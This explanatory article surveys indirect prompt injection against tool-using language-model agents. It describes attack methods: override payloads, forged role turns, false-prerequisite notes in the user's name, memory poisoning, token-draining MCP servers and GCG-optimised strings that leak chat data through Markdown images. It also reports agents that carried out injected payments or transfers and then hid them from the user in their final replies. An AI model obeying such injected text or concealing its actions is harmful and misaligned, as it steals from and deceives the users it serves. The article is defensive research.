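# Attacks on the tool calls of language-model agents: poisoned tool results, forced tool execution and data theft

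## What is a tool call, and where can an attacker interfere with it?

A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments. A language model writes the call, and another program, the runtime, executes it. The model and the runtime together make up an agent. Tool calls let a model search the web, query a database, send email or run code. Agents read a lot of text that neither their users nor their developers wrote, such as web pages, documentation and incoming email, and this text can influence which call the model writes next. An attacker who controls some of this text may be able to make the agent act against its user.

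### The loop

The model only reads and writes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide to its own models, divides tool calling into five steps.

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the arguments it takes.
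2. The model reads all of this and writes a tool call. It may also write several, or none.
3. The application executes the call with the arguments the model supplied.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the tool result added.
5. The model writes its final answer or a further call, and in the second case the application goes back to step 3.

The context is everything the model reads before it writes its next words, and it grows with every round. When the model writes its third call, the context holds the tool descriptions, the request, and the first two calls and their results. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop in more detail for chat products. The runtime scans the model's output as it appears, halts the model when it detects a call, executes the call, inserts the result into the context and lets the model continue.

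Tools do not have to run on the developer's machines. Anthropic's servers can execute web search and web fetch calls and return the results to the model, several times, before the application receives a response. In that case, the developer's code receives a web page only after the model has read it.

### What a call looks like

Fu and colleagues distinguish three families of syntax. The same harmless call looks like this in each of them, with the Python-like form first, then JSON, then the XML-like form:

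```
send_email(to="Ben", body="See you at ten.")

{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "Ben", "body": "See you at ten."}}

<function=send_email>{"to": "Ben", "body": "See you at ten."}</function>
```

In 2024 the GLM models used the first form and the Mistral models the second, with a special token marking the start of a call. Vendors change these details, but the runtime always reacts to the form of the text. None of the three formats has a field for the reason behind the call, so the runtime cannot tell from the call alone whether it came from the user's request or from a sentence in an email. OpenAI's strict mode makes the arguments fit the types the developer declared, so it ensures that a recipient is a string but doesn't check whether that string names the right person.

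A fourth kind of call, displaying a picture, is easy to overlook because it looks like formatting. Many chat products display the model's answers as Markdown, a light markup language in which `![caption](address)` stands for a picture. The user's browser fetches the picture from that address, and the request includes whatever the model wrote there. The model can thus cause data to be sent to an outside server without calling anything a developer would list as a tool. Fu and colleagues count Markdown rendering among an agent's tools for this reason. The user sees a picture, or nothing if the picture is one transparent pixel.

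### The Model Context Protocol

At first, an agent's developer usually wrote its tools too. That changed with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets outside servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The runtime sends a server a `tools/list` request and receives the names, descriptions and argument lists of the server's tools. It passes these to the model, and when the model picks a tool, the runtime sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments in JSON. The result may contain text, images or audio.

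The project's maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026 and reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads include automated installations, so the figure is not a count of users, but it does show that agents now commonly use external tools. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not prescribe how to ask them. The recommendation is a "should", while some other rules in the specification are a "must".

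### A mail assistant

An assistant might have four tools: `read_mail`, `read_calendar`, `send_email` and `open_url`. Its user writes, "Summarise my unread mail." In an ordinary run, the model calls `read_mail`, receives five messages, perhaps calls `read_calendar` because one of them proposes a meeting, and writes a summary. The task doesn't require `send_email` or `open_url`, but their definitions are in the context, and the runtime will execute either tool if the model writes the call.

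Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give this process a compact form. Let T be the user's task, C₁, C₂ and so on the calls, O₁, O₂ and so on their results, and M the model. Then the next call is a function of the task and everything that has happened so far:

```
Cₜ₊₁ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ))
```

An attacker who alters only the latest result, from Oₜ to O′ₜ, can alter the next call:

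```
C′ₜ₊₁ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, O′ₜ))
```

For the mail assistant, C₁ is the call to `read_mail` and O₁ is the five messages. If a stranger sent one of the five and wrote instructions into it, the second call may be `send_email` instead of `read_calendar`. For the third and fourth calls, the function's arguments still include the altered result, along with the call the attacker caused.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the same step as a draw from a probability distribution over possible actions, which is closer to how deployed models behave. The same poisoned email can work in one run and fail in the next, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

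An agent that could not depend on tool results would be useless, since a summary of mail has to depend on the mail. The arguments of a call often come from earlier results too. In the MCP specification's example, a shopping server returns a basket identifier, which the model copies into the arguments of later calls. He and colleagues therefore count a result's influence as an attack when it goes beyond what the user authorised. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a web page and write to Alice if it is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of the two the agent writes to, but getting the agent to write to Carol is an attack. They exclude the case in which a user asks the agent to complete every item on a to-do list that a stranger can edit, because the user has already given the stranger control. Many real requests, such as "deal with my inbox", fall between these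 two cases, and it is much harder to tell what the user has authorised.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers knew by 2022 that a user could type text that overrode a developer's instructions to a model, and they called this prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a third party could do the same by placing text where an application would later retrieve it. They named this technique indirect prompt injection. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so an agent that processes outside text comes close to executing a stranger's code.

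They tested the idea on their own chat application, using GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. Like the mail assistant above, it could read and send mail. It could also search, read the page the user had open, fetch addresses, consult an address book and store notes. In one demonstration, a message caused the application to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, spreading like a computer worm. In another, an injected instruction made the application fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. In a third, the application saved part of the injected text in its notes, and when it read them after a reset, it came under the attacker's influence again.

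These tests used only mock content, and the application could not reach any real systems. Greshake and colleagues also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the comments of a local web page. Bing Chat followed the instructions and often kept following them for the rest of the conversation. With GitHub Copilot, which completes program code, the injections worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs. The study describes individual sessions and gives no success rates, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

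Jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection share techniques but differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its vendor forbids, whereas in indirect prompt injection an honest user stands to lose money, data or a correct answer. Both attacks can use the same wording. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but Greshake and colleagues found that the chatbot obeyed such a prompt when it came in through a web page. Users have also jailbroken models through function calling, by getting the model to write forbidden content as the argument of a call instead of in its reply.

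### Where an attacker gets in

Yu and colleagues treat the set of tools as given. Adding the tool descriptions to the formula as an argument D gives M(D, T, (C₁, O₁), …). To interfere, an attacker needs write access to only one of D, T or the results.

Tool results give an attacker the most opportunities to interfere. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text into O₁ by sending a mail, and anyone who can send an invitation can put text into the calendar. Attacks through web pages are slower because the attacker has to wait for an agent to open the page, though search-engine optimisation can bring the page to more agents. The mail need not contain the whole payload, which is the part of the planted text that steers the model. Greshake and colleagues describe a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which for the mail assistant means a call to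 `open_url`.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the weakness as an inverted order of trust. An agent should give the most weight to its developer, then to the company that operates it, then to the user, and the least to text from its surroundings. Chu argues that, in practice, tool results return to the agent's planning as if they carried authority. Vendors label tool results in different ways. OpenAI's interface gives them their own type, and Anthropic's puts them in a marked block, although that block is inside a message with the user's role. But a label only identifies the source of the text, and current models do not reliably keep data and instructions apart.

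Tool descriptions come from whoever provides the tool. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the part of the context that holds the developer's standing instructions. If the mail assistant's owner adds a calendar tool from an outside MCP server, the server's description of that tool can end up next to the developer's rules before the user has asked for anything. A malicious provider can use this position to get the model to choose its tool. The MCP specification requires runtimes to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The description is a separate field that the model has to read to use the tool.

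The user writes the task T, but an attacker can still influence it if the user pastes in a prompt from elsewhere. He and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter T. Fu and colleagues, however, point to marketplaces where users trade prompts for jobs such as polishing a cover letter, and their own attack hides its purpose in a string no reader can interpret. A web page can also secretly add text to a passage that a visitor copies.

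Images can enter by any of these routes except the written description. An image may arrive as an attachment, appear on a web page or come from the user, and it can contain instructions that a person would not notice but a model that reads images can detect.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute an input that produces a chosen output, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Fu et al. assume an intermediate attacker who has the weights of a similar open model, because many commercial products were developed from open ones. He et al. distinguish a realistic attacker, who knows neither the task nor the defence, from an adaptive one, who knows both and can watch the agent respond. They consider the adaptive attacker unlikely outside a laboratory and include it as a stress test.

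### What an attacker can change

A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, and the number of calls can vary from run to run. An attacker can therefore change which tool the agent calls, what arguments it passes, and how many calls it makes.

He and colleagues distinguish attacks on control flow from attacks on data flow. An attack on control flow adds a tool that the task does not need. For example, the user asks only for a summary of their mail, but the agent ends up calling `send_email`. An attack on data flow keeps the same tools but changes their inputs. If the user had asked the assistant to summarise the mail and send the summary to a colleague, the task would already require `send_email`, and the attacker would only have to change the recipient or the text. They regard data-flow attacks as harder to stop, because removing every tool the task does not need no longer helps.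 An attacker can also increase the number of calls by giving the agent a task that keeps it busy, or reduce it to zero with injected text that leads the model to treat a tool as out of order.

Chu sorts attackers' goals into the three traditional categories of computer security. Confidentiality suffers when private data reaches someone who should not have it. The mail assistant can cause this by emailing the inbox's contents, opening a URL that contains them, or displaying a Markdown image. Integrity suffers when the agent does or reports something the user did not intend. It might accept a meeting nobody agreed to, or leave one sender's message out of the summary. Greshake and colleagues list hiding particular emails as a possible attack. That omission requires no tool calls beyond those the user wanted. He and colleagues exclude such harms, in which only the agent's text is wrong, from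 the scope of their defence.

Attacks on availability make the agent slow, expensive or useless. Chu surveyed 116 papers, classifying them all alone, and found that integrity was the dominant goal at every layer of an agent and availability a rare one. Chu's explanation is that attackers seldom choose agents as targets for denial of service. The survey's search left out most conference talks and vendor advisories, so it is a better measure of what academics study than of what attackers do. Some loss of service would also be hard to recognise as an attack. Greshake and colleagues disrupted Bing Chat by corrupting its search queries or the results, which led the model to make up content.

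## How does a poisoned tool result take over an agent?

An attack on the mail assistant can start with an ordinary email. A stranger emails the user and, below the greeting, asks whoever handles the mailbox to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The next morning, the user asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail.

The model calls `read_mail`, and the stranger's message enters the context with the rest of the mail. The model acts on the stranger's request instead of summarising it. It writes a call to `send_email`, which the runtime executes like any other call. The model then writes the summary.

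The attack succeeded because the model followed an instruction that it should only have reported. The mail server, the runtime and the tools all worked as their developers intended, and the attacker didn't have to break into anything.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The runtime inserts special tokens called role markers at the start and end of each stretch of system, user, model or tool text to show its source. A database can receive a command separately from its data, so that it never executes the data, but a language model has only the one sequence, which includes the markers. Vendors therefore train models to follow the user's text and to treat tool results only as information.

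Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models learn this distinction. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put real users' messages inside tool markers, where a planted instruction would sit. In four open models, the probe still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and at most 20% of being a tool result. The models' internal representation depended more on how the text sounded than on its label.

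This confusion also predicted whether an agent followed a hidden command. Ye and colleagues hid the same file-stealing command in web pages using 212 different wrappers, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts against an agent summarising a page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text and 70% of the time when it scored it as most like user text. This is a correlation, and the wrappers differ in other ways, but the pattern also held among the wrappers that claimed to come from the user.

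A model trained to resist these attacks may learn to notice when text comes from a tool, which would protect it against any wording, or it may learn only to recognise familiar attacks and others like them. In another test, a web page contained a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts, except on the open model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding a passage that imitated the model's own private reasoning and concluded that the upload was acceptable raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%.

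The imitation worked because of its style. In chat tests, absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but rewording the passages to remove that style cut success from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models have memorised attacks and do not reliably perceive roles, which would explain why a model can pass a fixed test and then fail on a new wording. The conclusion may not hold for the newest systems, because they probed only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and attacked no commercial model newer than GPT-5.

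### Forms of payload

Handwritten payloads differ mainly in the reason they give the model to obey. A plain command only names the action. An override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A forged message appears to come from a more trusted author. It may be signed with the user's name, or it may imitate role markers so that the tool result seems to end and a new system or user message seems to begin.

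Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) compared these forms in *Will the User Ever Know?* using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. They ran 949 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, on Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without defences. The ranges below run from the least to the most vulnerable model. The last column counts only successful attacks that the agent's final reply did not reveal.

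| Payload | Attack succeeded | Succeeded and stayed out of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 2.7–3.9% | 0.2–1.4% |
| Override | 3.0–9.1% | 0.3–2.0% |
| Forged turns (three models) | 17.1–32.1% | 1.5–8.2% |
| Note in the user's name | 19.6–41.8% | 9.8–34.7% |
| User's note with an order to resume the task | 32.5–55.4% | 17.9–38.5% |

The note in the user's name also contains a false prerequisite, a claim that the model must do something else before it can solve the original task. Because the attacker presents the extra step as necessary for the user's task instead of a replacement for it, the model's training to complete tasks works in the attacker's favor.

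In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, varying the wording of the injected instructions but keeping the attacker's goal the same. In 20 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini obeyed 15 payloads that assigned it a new role, 12 that claimed urgent authority, 11 that presented the extra action as part of a complete answer, and 5 that simply asked. With so few trials, none of the other wordings differed from the authority wording by a statistically significant amount. Still, a filter that looks only for urgent language would miss the simple requests that worked.

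Other payloads are written to look like part of the task. In one of Rashidi's scenarios, the user asked for a summary of a financial report, and the file contained a notice that the data must also go to a regulator. The agent sent it to the address given, which the attacker controlled. In another scenario, the user wanted a thank-you email sent to the team, and the agent never obeyed a planted request to secretly copy in an outsider. Rashidi suggests that a request works better when it resembles the next step of the task. But the scenarios also differed in how secretive or destructive the requested action was, so we can't tell from them how much resemblance alone matters.

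### Would the user notice?

An agent's final reply may be the only part of its work that a user reads. In one AgentDojo run, the user asked for their total spending in March 2022. Qwen3-235B followed an injected instruction to send money to the attacker's account, then reported the total without mentioning the payment. Asked the same question, Llama 3.3 70B followed an injected instruction to change the user's password and said so at the start of its reply. Lee and colleagues call the first outcome covert and the second overt.

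GPT-4o judged whether each attack was covert, meaning that the agent's final reply didn't reveal it. It received the user's task, the attacker's goal and the final reply. A reply counted as revealing if, for example, it named a recipient who appeared only in the injected task or described an action outside the user's request. When in doubt, GPT-4o was to assume that the reply revealed nothing. As a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two human annotators labelled 500 successful attacks. GPT-4o counted 198 as covert, Claude 214 and the humans 201. These totals are close, but they don't prove that the judges agreed on the same cases.

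The share of successful attacks on each model that stayed hidden is the last column of the table divided by the one before it. For the note in the user's name, about half stayed hidden on GPT-4o-mini and 83% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a user who read the reply carefully could have noticed between 17 and 50% of the successful attacks. Forged turns were much easier to notice, and on Llama the reply revealed more than 90% of them.

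Whether a successful attack is overt or covert depends largely on what the agent does last, because its final reply tends to describe its most recent work. Among 2,087 successful attacks, the agent stopped right after the injected action in 71% of the overt runs, but returned to the user's task before finishing in 68% of the covert ones. Lee and colleagues therefore added an instruction to the existing payloads telling the agent to resume the user's task. On Llama, this raised the covert success rate of forged turns from 2.6% to 26.3% of all runs.

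Their full attack, in the last row of the table, produced the most covert successes on every model. But compared with the ordinary note in the user's name, it raised the share of successes that were covert only on Llama, from 54% to 73%. That share fell on the other three models, where the full attack produced more covert successes only because it succeeded more often overall. The extra order may have added little concealment because the ordinary note already tells the agent that it can solve the original task afterwards.

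No real users took part, so the study doesn't show whether they would notice something wrong with a covert reply. Some might become suspicious of a wrong or missing answer, since Qwen completed only 35% of the users' tasks correctly under the full attack, compared with 90% without an attack. An overt reply comes too late to prevent the harm, because the agent has already sent the money or changed the password.

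### Where the payload appears

An attacker who controls one web page or one calendar entry cannot choose when the agent reads it, or whether it does. InjecAgent, an older benchmark of 1,054 cases, avoids this question by planting its payload in the result of the first call. Rashidi tested five positions, with each of the 20 scenarios designed around a sequence of three tools. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen address, file or other target appeared in the arguments of a call that takes an action, such as sending an email. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with the authority wording:

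| Position of the poisoned result | Runs that reached it | Runs in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 |

Most of the decline happened because the agent finished before it reached the payload. When the user asked about the week's meetings, for instance, the agent called the calendar tool and answered, so it never opened the poisoned contact list. Among agents that reached the payload, the share that obeyed it also fell, from 67% at the first position to 57% and then 29%, but the last two figures come from only seven runs each. Rashidi proposes that reading harmless results first keeps the agent focused on its task, but acknowledges that the longer tasks may differ in other ways.

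Positions 4 and 5 lie outside the planned sequences, so the zeros there are weak evidence about agents that do longer work. A programming error also kept the payload from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position, and these are counted as runs in which the payload never arrived. Only the drop from the first position to the second was statistically significant.

The turn limit made almost no difference. With limits of three, five and seven turns, GPT-4o-mini followed 12, 12 and 13 of the 20 payloads at the first position, and the results at the second and third positions were the same under all three limits. Most tasks ended within three calls, so the agent rarely read more when the limit was higher.

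Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the payloads at any position. At the first position, however, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it could not have seen the payload in those. A model that rarely uses tools will look safe in such a test but would be less useful as an assistant.

### Payloads that persist

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTSYS* that a planted instruction gives an attacker repeated chances because it stays in the context for every later call. In four-step AgentDojo runs, the attack succeeded 61% of the time when the payload arrived in the first round, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

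These figures are consistent with the argument but do not prove it. A payload in the last result of a run has, by definition, caused no further tool call, so the zero in the fourth round is unsurprising. A successful attack can also lengthen a run by adding calls, so sorting runs by length partly sorts them by success. Rashidi's results also suggest caution, because the agent in those tests often never reached the later payloads.

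Clearing the context removes the payload unless the agent has stored it somewhere else. Suppose the stranger's email tells the mail assistant to save a note that invoices always go to a certain address, and the assistant does. A week later, the runtime loads the saved notes into a fresh context, where the attacker's sentence looks like the assistant's own note. The original email is no longer in the context to show where the sentence came from. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the basic technique in 2023, using an application they had built that kept notes.

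Chu treats memory attacks as a separate class because the harm may come weeks after the injection, in an unrelated session. One attack in the survey, MINJA, plants false memories through queries alone, with a reported injection success rate of 98.2%. MINJA's attacker queries the agent directly, so the figure doesn't measure how often a poisoned tool result would reach memory. Other work in the survey found that planted memories can redirect an agent's actions in later tasks. Chu's search, which ran to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so it is hard to compare agents on this risk.

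### False data without instructions

A tool result can harm the user even if it contains no instructions for the model. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send a contract to their lawyer, but a stranger posing as the lawyer has emailed the user a new address. The assistant looks up the lawyer's address, finds the stranger's and copies it into `send_email`. The user wanted that call and the attacker changed only the recipient, so this is an attack on data flow.

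Even a model that perfectly distinguished tool results from user messages could be fooled this way, because it would know only that the address was data. To check the address, the agent would need another source, such as an address book that strangers can't edit. The success rates above don't measure this risk, because Lee et al. and Rashidi tested whether agents carried out planted instructions.

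Tone might also influence an agent. Ye and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic product page could make the model more enthusiastic and lead it to recommend the product. They did not test this and leave it as a question for future research.

### Results that waste time and money

Some attacks leave the answer correct but make the model generate much more text to reach it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious MCP servers that split a one-step request into many steps. Each call to the tool requires a segment number and a long list of numbers. The server then returns a progress report with a request for the next segment, or an instruction to try again if the model has shortened the list. It returns the real result only after the last segment. A limit on the length of a single reply doesn't stop this, because the extra text is spread over several calls.

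The tests covered six models in a simulator, on tasks that normally need one tool. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B went from an average of 260 output tokens per request to 81,830. In 96.2% of these runs, the attack lengthened the work and the agent still completed the user's task, compared with an ordinary task success rate of 98.1%. Across the six models and two benchmarks, output grew by a factor of 66 to 658. Other work running on the same hardware slowed by about half. Safety models reviewed the full record of each run and flagged fewer than 3% of runs, presumably because long lists of numbers contain nothing harmful.

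This attacker needs more control than someone who sends a poisoned email. The server also changes the descriptions of the tool's arguments. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to improve the wording. Handwritten versions still produced tens of thousands of tokens per request but worked less reliably.

Simpler attacks need control of only the tool results. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes one attack that pads the results with repetitive text. Another intercepts each call and returns a false timeout error with an instruction to retry. The tool never runs, so retrying gets the agent no closer to finishing. Real services also time out, and retrying is often the right response. According to *Clawdrain* (2026), there is still little evidence from deployed systems about resource attacks delivered through third-party skills, which are add-on instructions that extend an agent.

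## How can an unreadable string force a chosen tool call?

The payloads described so far are ordinary sentences whose purpose a reader could guess. An attacker can also use a program to build a payload piece by piece, keeping whatever makes the model more likely to write a chosen tool call. The result may look like a jumble of languages and symbols. In *Imprompter*, Fu and colleagues used such strings to make two commercial chat assistants write calls that would send words from a user's conversation to an outside server.

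In the main scenario, a job applicant pastes a prompt from a marketplace into the chat along with her cover letter. The assistant replies with an invisible Markdown image, so the reply looks empty. To display the image, her browser requests an address that includes her name, her email address and other details from the letter.

### Why a tool call is a hard target

Automated jailbreaks usually search for text that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure" or a similar phrase. That target is short, in ordinary language, and the same every time. After such an opening, the model tends to continue with the forbidden content without further help from the attacker.

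The model has to write the whole tool call in the right format, or the runtime will not execute it. The arguments also have to change with the conversation, which the attacker has never seen. The string therefore has to work as a multi-step instruction to pick out the important words, join them with slashes, and put them into an address on the attacker's server. Fu and colleagues chose this task because most of the agents they surveyed could open web addresses and users often share private information in chats. This task is also harder than making an agent delete a file or book a hotel, where the call can be the same for every user.

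The search requires a model's weights, so Fu and colleagues ran it on two open models, Mistral Nemo and GLM-4-9B, and assumed that the developers' assistants, LeChat and ChatGLM, used similar models. They also attacked Llama 3.1 70B in an agent they built.

### What the search minimises

To improve a string, the search needs a number that shows how close the string is to working. Let x be the string, c₁ to cₘ a set of conversations, and yⱼ the call that the attacker wants in conversation cⱼ. The basic loss is the average negative log-probability of the wanted call:

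```
L(x) = −(1/m) Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | cⱼ, x)
```

If the model would write the wanted call with a probability of 1%, the loss for that conversation is 4.6. The loss falls to 0.7 at 50% and to zero at 100%. Averaging the loss over many conversations favours strings that work in general over strings that work in only one.

The conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. For each of 100 conversations, Fu and colleagues asked the model under attack to list some keywords and built the target call from its answer. The string then only had to make the model output words that it had already listed as keywords.

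A reply that nearly matches the target can still fail, because one wrong bracket may keep the runtime from recognising the call. In a long target, one bracket has little effect on L, so the second part of the loss covers only s, the opening that all the target calls share. For GLM-4's browser tool, s runs from the tool's name to the attacker's domain.

```
L_syn(x)   = −(1/m) Σⱼ log P(s | cⱼ, x)
L_joint(x) = L(x) + λ · L_syn(x)
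```

The log-probability of a whole call equals that of its opening plus that of the remainder given the opening. L already includes the opening once, so the joint loss counts the opening 1 + λ times and the stolen words only once. A larger λ puts more weight on producing a valid call and relatively less on what the call contains.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Finding the best single replacement by trying every token in every position would take about four million trials for a string of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which other researchers published in 2023 for jailbreaks, first narrows the list using the gradient of the loss. The gradient estimates how much the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary took a given position. The estimate is rough because the gradient describes tiny changes, and a token can only be swapped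 whole. GCG therefore uses it to choose candidates, then runs the model to measure their actual loss.

Suppose the string has two positions, the vocabulary has four words (lamp, river, seven and green), and the search starts from "lamp lamp" with a loss of 4.6. There are six possible swaps. The search keeps the two most promising for each position and tests those four:

| Swap | Estimated loss | Loss when tested |
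|---|---|---|
| First word to "river" | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| First word to "seven" | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Second word to "green" | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Second word to "seven" | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The estimate favoured "river", but this swap makes the string worse when tested. The search keeps "lamp green", which raised the probability of the wanted call from 1% to 5%, and starts the next round from there. The method is greedy because it takes the best change in each round, even if a different change would lead to a better result later. It does not select for text that makes sense to a person.

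Fu and colleagues considered the 256 most promising tokens for each position, tested a random selection of them, and kept the ten best strings for the next round. They also changed the method in three ways.

Jailbreak searches often start from a row of exclamation marks, but this almost never worked for such a demanding target. Fu and colleagues therefore started from an English description of the attack and scattered punctuation through it to give the search more tokens to change.

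If the search starts from English text, the resulting string may still be readable. To prevent this, the researchers masked the vocabulary rather than adding a readability term to the loss. For example, they barred English words as replacements, so the search had to use other scripts and symbols. If a string still revealed its purpose, they replaced the revealing words with punctuation and ran the search again. They always barred special tokens reserved for formatting, because live products may handle them in unexpected ways.

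The third change saved time by using only a random sample of the conversations in each round. Most searches took less than a day, on one graphics processor for the smaller models and three for Llama.

### Results on the open models

Fu and colleagues tested the strings on 100 other conversations, three times each. The table gives the share of replies that contained a valid call. The plain prompt is a handwritten English instruction for the same attack, and the starting text is the version with added punctuation.

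| Model and tool | Plain prompt | Starting text | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, Markdown picture | 86% | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| GLM-4, browser (words as a search query) | 32.3% | 5.7% | 92.4% |
| GLM-4, browser (words as a path) | 63.6% | 45.6% | 87.0% |
| GLM-4, Markdown picture | 0% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, browser | 72.3% | 72.7% | 79.0% |

On Mistral Nemo, the search raised the rate of valid calls by 17 percentage points over the starting text, but by only 4 over a plain-English prompt. GPT-4o judged that the words in 83.7% of replies to the optimised string captured something important about the conversation, compared with 38.3% for the plain-English prompt, although Fu and colleagues consider GPT-4o an unreliable judge of this. On GLM-4 the search made a much larger difference, and the Markdown picture attack went from never working to usually working.

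They measured how unreadable a string was by its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. On Mistral Nemo the perplexity rose from 348 to 5,413, while ordinary prose scores below 10. The measurement involved no human readers. The published strings still show the attacker's domain, and some contain English fragments about keywords and slashes, so a suspicious reader might work out what they do, though someone looking for help with a cover letter might not try.

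### Results on LeChat and ChatGLM

Fu and colleagues then used the strings unchanged on the live products. Because of daily limits, they ran each of 98 conversations only once. LeChat wrote a valid call in 84.7% of the runs and ChatGLM in 99.0%. Word-extraction precision, the share of words in those calls that came from the conversation, was 70.1% on LeChat and 62.5% on ChatGLM, down from 87.2% and 77.1% on the open models. Fu and colleagues suspect that the live products' formatting caused the decline, since real replies contained code blocks and search results, while the training conversations were plain text.

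Precision is calculated only over valid calls, because a reply without one sends no stolen words to check. A prompt that rarely produces a valid call can therefore still have high precision.

An experiment with personal data illustrates the problem. Fu and colleagues took 49 conversations about jobs, visas and other applications from WildChat, another public collection, and filled in invented details where the originals had been redacted. They used 24 to compute new strings and 25 to test them. For this experiment they also tried a plain English prompt on the live products:

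| Prompt on LeChat | Valid calls | Precision | Share of personal details taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| Plain English | 44.0% | 80.2% | 48.2% |

The last two columns, where the plain prompt scores higher, leave out the 14 conversations in which it failed. If these count as zero, it took about 21% of the personal details, half as much as the optimised string. The 70.4% is somewhat too low, because it counts the subject of the conversation as an error, although the attack was meant to send the subject along with the personal details.

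Fu and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack on LeChat had a success rate of nearly 80%. Their precision was 79.8% on the local copy of Mistral Nemo, but only 70.4% on LeChat itself, as shown in the table.

One string made ChatGLM write a valid tool call in 96% of runs, but the call always contained a piece of the string instead of personal data. Another string, which had done worse on the open model, extracted 63% of the personal details. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM ran a larger and quite different model from the one they used to search for the strings.

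All of these tests put the string in the user's own message. Fu and colleagues mention web pages and emails as other routes, but a string in a tool result would also have to override the user's request. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the pasted-prompt attack than for an attack through the mail assistant's inbox.

### How Mistral responded

Fu and colleagues reported the attack to Mistral on 9 September 2024. The company rated it medium severity and, four days later, stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside servers. Fu and colleagues confirmed that this ended the data theft. They reached the ChatGLM team only after several attempts, and the team had just begun work on the problem when the study came out.

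Mistral's change stopped the browser from fetching the picture but did not alter the model, so the same string could still make the model write the picture's address. Sending data out through a picture's address was already a known method. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes Roman Samoilenko's use of it against ChatGPT in April 2023, and OpenAI began to restrict it that December. In *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, Willison considers disguising the prompt to be the new part of *Imprompter*.

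### Do optimised payloads beat handwritten ones?

Later studies used automated search to find payloads for tool results, which an agent reads while working on a real task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with a method that produces readable text, using 80 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo.

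Hofer and colleagues' version of GCG leaves the attacker's goal in plain English and optimises 15 tokens before it and 15 after it. *Imprompter* raises the probability of the call itself, but this version targets a sentence in which the agent announces the action, such as "I will delete all files in the directory". The announcement names the action, so it is more specific than the "Sure" targeted in jailbreaks, and it avoids the call's fragile syntax. In a smaller test, targeting the announcement succeeded in about 13% of attempts, compared with about 5% for the exact call.

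The readable method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), doesn't need the weights of the agent's model. One language model writes several payloads, the agent processes them, and a second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The first model then uses the scores, the agent's replies and any tool calls to write variations on the best attempts.

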